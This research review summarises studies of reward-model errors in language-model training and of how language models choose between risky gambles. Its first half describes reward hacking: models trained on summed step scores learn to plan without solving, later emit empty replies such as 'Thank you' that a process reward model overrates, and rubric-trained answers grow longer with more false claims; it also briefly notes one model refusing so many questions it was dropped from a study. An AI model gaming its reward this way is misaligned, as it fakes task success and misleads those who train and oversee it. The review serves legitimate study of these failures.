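Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores on random text roughly followed a bell curve, as did Starling's scores on the chatbot's text. Starling's scores on random text were harder to classify.

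Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so the researchers also searched directly for text that Starling would overrate. The best result scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chatbot. But the chatbot was very unlikely to produce that text. Using it 1% of the time would mean a divergence of 13.35 from the chatbot and would raise the average score by only about 0.02. A more powerful search might find a worse example.

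These measurements don't explain why earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that training hard against small reward models eventually lowers true quality. That shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on quality, and they give an example in which only mediocre answers get noisy scores. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers, so strong optimisation brings quality back to average even though no error has a heavy tail. Gui and colleagues' results on programming are another reason for caution, because one of the reward models that failed in their tests was a Starling model of the same size.

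### Mistakes among the best answers

A reward model that ranks the best answers in the wrong order can mislead training even without giving any huge scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analyse a case where both true quality and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the probability of an answer with score $r$ by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a common factor. At $\beta = 0.1$, this multiplier is about 22,000 times as large for a score of 1 as for a score of 0.

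If the reward model is perfect, this raises average quality from 0.5 to 0.90. If it ranks the worse half of the answers backwards, the average is still 0.90, because the trained model rarely produces those answers. If it ranks the better half backwards, the average is only 0.60. The divergence is 1.3 in all three cases, so measuring it would not reveal the errors. With the better half reversed, weaker optimisation would have given a slightly higher average (0.63), and stronger optimisation would bring it back towards 0.5.

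The analysis assumes that equally good answers always get the same score, so it leaves out random errors. It also doesn't use extreme values. It relies instead on the fact that training concentrates on the top-ranked answers, whatever the highest score is.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to improve the scoring of top answers. They used rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that another model checks one by one. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each question and revised it after comparing pairs of answers from other models. When it used four pairs, it repeatedly compared the two answers that scored highest under the current rubric. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each set of rubrics and had GPT-4.1 compare each trained model's answers with those of a stronger model.

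| Rubrics | Wins on health questions | Good answers ranked correctly | Weaker answers ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 21.7% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four pairs from a stronger model | 31.4% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four pairs from varied strong models | 34.4% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

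(The accuracy figures count ties as mistakes, so a figure below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing.)

Higher accuracy among good answers was mostly accompanied by more wins. In longer training runs, models trained on the initial rubrics or on those revised with a single pair peaked early and then got worse, while the final set of rubrics delayed the decline. But varied pairs produced more wins than pairs from one model, despite slightly lower accuracy among the best answers, so other factors must matter too. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, which may have inflated the results, although scores on a separate health benchmark also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351.

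Rubrics can still reward the wrong things. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 rubric items and found that most of the weight went to things an answer should contain and little to things it should avoid. During training, the share of items satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Answers also became longer and made more incorrect claims. The study can't show that the imbalance caused these changes, but they would be a natural result of training on such rubrics.

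### Adding up step scores or taking the lowest

Process reward models score each step of a solution separately. Reinforcement learning usually credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that this led models to pursue high-scoring kinds of step rather than solve the problem. They instead credit every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one with that lowest score, and give later steps no credit or blame.

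Here is how the two rules treat a made-up solution that starts with three sensible planning steps and then goes wrong:

| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.9 | 1.9 | −0.5 |
| Planning | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Planning | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Wrong calculation | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Wrong answer | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, training makes the planning more likely and the attempt at a solution less likely, even though all five scores are reasonable. A model can then learn to plan without ever solving anything. If the reward is the lowest step score instead, good planning can't make up for a wrong calculation.

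Adding up rewards is the right rule when each reward has value on its own, as on the ten-step paths. A planning step has little value if the answer is wrong, so the sum of the step scores is a poor measure of the solution. The minimum step score is a better measure because one bad step can ruin a proof.

Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on about 8,000 problems and tested it on five benchmarks, where it had averaged 39.5% before training. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average was around 30%. With the minimum, they report an average of 49.3% (the five scores they list average 48.3%), about the same as with training on checked final answers.

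Using the minimum delayed the problem but didn't remove it. Around step 270, the model began to give empty or irrelevant answers such as "Thank you." The process reward model gave these high scores because its score for each step didn't depend on whether a solution followed. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable over the steps compared and raised the average to 53.3%, though most of that gain came from a single benchmark.

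## Language models choosing between risky options

Researchers have given language models the same choice tasks that psychologists give people. When models from 2024 learned about the options from feedback, they mostly neglected rare jackpots, as people do. Results vary more when models read the odds instead. Most of the newest models choose by expected value, but one from 2025 kept choosing a long shot that loses money on average.

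### A hundred choices with feedback

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small models from 2024. Each agent made 100 choices between two options with unknown payoffs and, after each choice, saw the payoffs of both. Some agents had the earlier rounds only as a chat conversation, while others got the full record again in every prompt. The researchers also had 110 people do the tasks.

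Two of the four tasks had a rare outcome. The table shows how often each group chose the risky option over a guaranteed 0, with ranges covering the two prompt formats.

| Risky option | Average payoff | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of +1, otherwise −10 | −0.1 | 82–90% | 74–85% | 71% |
| 10% chance of +10, otherwise −1 | +0.1 | 33–49% | 14–16% | 28% |

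Both models and people chose as if the rare outcome hardly counted, even though it was the most extreme one in its task. Their mistakes lost them few points, because the two options differed by only a tenth of a point on average.

The models reached these averages differently from people. The rule of picking whatever paid more in the last round matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices, depending on the model and format, but only 67% of people's. After the risky option paid 10, the models usually chose it in the next round and neglected it again in the round after that. People were least influenced by a rare outcome three rounds after it happened, then became more sensitive to it for about ten rounds, as if it were due again. A surprise also made people, but not the models, more likely to switch. People left the risky option 67% of the time after it paid 10, compared with 48% after an ordinary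 loss of 1.

The rule "stay after a gain, otherwise switch" explains GPT-4o mini's 49% better than an attraction to the jackpot does. In the chat format, 92% of the model's choices in that task fitted this rule. Neither 0 nor −1 is a gain, so an agent following the rule alternates between the options until it wins, and takes the gamble about 53% of the time.

An agent that copies the last round's winner can't have an outlier-driven preference, because the size of the prize doesn't affect its choice. In the earlier choice between a sure 36 points and a 10% chance of 270, it would gamble 10% of the time, and it would do the same if the prize were 27,000.

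### When the neighbouring option sets the standard

Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) found in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* that several models judged a payoff partly by comparing it with the other payoffs on offer at the time. They had first reported this in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), which tested GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B.

This bias can look like a preference for a jackpot. Suppose a model learns about the 10% chance of 270 alongside a sure 18, and about the sure 36 alongside a sure 50. The gamble pays 9 points more on average than the option it was paired with, while the sure 36 pays 14 less. A model that stored only these differences would later choose the gamble over the sure 36 and lose an average of 9 points each time. It would make the same mistake if the gamble were replaced with a sure 27, so the size of the prize would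 not be the cause.

Hayes and colleagues also found preliminary signs of relative values in the internal activity of a model trained only to predict text. The bias therefore may not come from later training to follow instructions.

### A losing long shot with stated odds

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of an outlier-driven preference. Six models started with $100. In each round they could stop and keep their money, or bet on one of three gambles that all lost money on average. For the two open models, the gambles were a 50% chance of 1.8 times the stake, a 25% chance of 3.6 times and a 10% chance of 9 times. Each lost 10% of the stake on average, so stopping at once gave the highest expected balance.

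The table shows how often four of the models chose the riskiest gamble. (Many replies from GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini broke off before the final decision, which makes their figures unreliable.)

| Model | No instruction to set a goal | Told to set its own goal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.1% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 28.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.9% | 0.4% |

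Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly preferred the largest, rarest payoff, even though it could have stopped at no cost. It went bankrupt in about half of the games where it had no goal and about two thirds of those where it had one. The other models' figures show that this isn't a general trait of language models.

Choosing the long shot can also be sensible, depending on the player's goal. Suppose someone bets 10 dollars at a time and wants to reach 150 dollars before going broke. They succeed about 53% of the time with the 10% gamble but only about a quarter of the time with the 50% gamble, because the average loss adds up over many small bets. This may partly explain why most models chose the riskiest gamble more often when asked to set a goal. It doesn't explain Gemini's 88%, unless the model was aiming for a profit without being asked to.

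*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) ran a second test with smaller stakes, giving 20 models three pairs of gambles. One pair offered a 10% chance of 7 or a 20% chance of 4. The 10% gamble has the lower expected value, 0.7 against 0.8, but prospect theory with its 1992 parameters gives it the higher value.

The models fell into two groups. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which work through a problem before they answer, mostly chose the option with the higher expected value. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 followed expected value much less closely, and their choices changed with the order of the options. Open models trained in mathematical reasoning differed from their counterparts without that training in a similar way. The main results combine all three pairs of gambles, so they don't show how often each model chose the 7. The weighting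 curve fitted to GPT-5.1 gives a 10% chance a weight of about 14%, which isn't enough to favour the 7, though Ge and colleagues warn against reading such curves too precisely.

When the models saw lists of past payoffs instead of odds, the conversational models' choices moved much further from expected value, while those of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed. Some of the apparent errors may have been reasonable, because if each list has 20 payoffs, the option with the 7 pays more in total about 41% of the time by luck, and the study used only four lists of each length.

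### Models released in 2026

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, most of them from 2026. In one test, a model chose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount that varied from 5 to 15 tokens. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. GPT-5.6 counts as risk-neutral because the sure amounts rose in whole tokens, and a risk-neutral model switches from the gamble to the sure amount between 9 and 10.

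Most of the other new models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were also close to neutral. They usually chose the option with the higher expected value, even when the story included reasons for caution. The main exception was Claude Opus 5, which was strongly cautious in six of 13 realistic scenarios, such as one about how much autonomy an AI system should have. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of the analysis.

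Several new models became more cautious as the sums grew. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10% of a gamble's average payoff for certainty when that average was 10 dollars, and 24% when it was 10 million dollars. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share rose from zero to about 8%. If this carries over to jackpots, a very large prize should attract these models less than its expected value warrants.

But every gamble in the study had even odds, and someone who is cautious about even odds can still prefer long shots. A person who follows prospect theory with its 1992 parameters would value the even chance of 20 at about 7.5, almost the same as GPT-4.1 did, but would take the 10% chance of 270 over the sure 36. Mikaelson and colleagues say that rare, extreme payoffs still need testing.

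### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to have tested whether a 2026 model that learns payoffs from feedback will choose a rare, extreme prize over an option that pays more on average. In Horowitz and Plonsky's study, the option with the rare prize also paid more on average, so choosing it was not a mistake. Lee and colleagues tested a rare prize that paid less on average, but they used older models and stated the odds.

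Researchers could test for this preference by having language models choose between a sure 36 and a 10% chance of 270. Each model would make several hundred choices and see both payoffs after each one. In a separate group of runs, researchers would also state the odds. With enough feedback, a model that averages payoffs should settle on the sure 36, and one that copies the last winning option should gamble about 10% of the time. A model that chooses the option with the highest payoff seen so far would gamble nearly always. If researchers then lowered the sure payment to 18, the averaging model should switch to the gamble, while the other two should not change how often they gamble.

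Researchers could separate the effects of rarity and extremity by adding choices between sure payments of 400 and 410 to half the runs. The 270 would then no longer be the best payoff in the setting, but its odds and its alternative would stay the same. If models gambled less in those runs, the extremity of the prize must have mattered. Raising the sure payment offered against the gamble and asking models for their estimates, as researchers have done with people, would show how strong any preference was and whether it came from a wrong estimate.

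### Answers from the textbook

Language models are trained on many discussions of famous gambles, so a human-like answer may be recalled from that text. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) used a close variant of the Allais paradox with two choices. The first is between a certain $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, and the second is between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. People choose the $3,000 option more often when it is certain, and the researchers measured how much more often models did.

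The difference was zero for the original GPT-3, 24 percentage points for a version trained to follow instructions, and 67 points for a later version also trained on human feedback. Mistral 7B went from 3 points to 29 after instruction training. These models are now outdated. The training data for all versions of GPT-3 presumably included text about the puzzle, so exposure to that text was not enough to produce the bias. Further training may still have taught the later versions to give the answer found in that text.

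The simplest precaution is to change the numbers, as Ge and colleagues did, but a model may still recognise a 10% chance of 7 as a typical textbook problem. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) instead changes the rules of the St. Petersburg game, in which a coin decides how often a prize doubles. In the usual version, very rare, enormous prizes make the expected payoff infinite, yet people bid only small amounts. One variant caps the prize. If it starts at 2 and can't exceed 1,024, the game is worth 11 on average, so a bidder who follows expected value should bid far less than in the uncapped game, while a bidder who repeats the famous human answer has no reason to change it.

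*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tests copying more directly. Before models chose among six coin-toss lotteries, the researchers told them how people had supposedly chosen. One account described people who avoided losses, and another people who sought gains. A model with a stable attitude to risk should choose much the same way after either account.

A model's familiarity with the literature could also hide a preference. If the model recognises a gambling problem, it may calculate the expected value because that is the textbook method, but behave differently when the same payoffs appear in the middle of a task.

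### Calculating and then acting

A model can calculate the right answer and still not act on it. Mikaelson and colleagues examined replies in which older models chose against the expected value. For most of these models, at least 93% of those replies included an expected value, and it was rarely wrong. The models based their choices on details of the story instead. The newer models differ mainly in following the calculation.

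The gap can be wider over many steps. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 2 27B, a 2024 model, choose among several buttons 50 times. They asked it to score each button, adding a bonus for those it had rarely tried, and to press the one with the highest score. It identified the right button 87% of the time. When it did, it pressed that button in only 21% of cases, and in 58% it pressed the best of those it had already tried.

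In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), language-model agents chose 50 times between two other agents to do a task. They mostly settled on one within a few rounds and stayed with it, though it was sometimes the worse one. A model that settles this early would usually miss a good jackpot, like the simulated learner that always picked the option with the higher average so far.

Losses during a game can also change a model's behaviour. Lee and colleagues let Llama 3.1 8B play a slot machine that lost 10% of each bet on average. The model went bankrupt in 5% of games when it chose its stake once and had to keep it, but in 85% when it could choose again every round under the same limit. A single question about the slot machine would not have revealed this difference.

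A model's stated preferences are also a weak guide to its actions. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty described their later actions much better than their stated preferences did.
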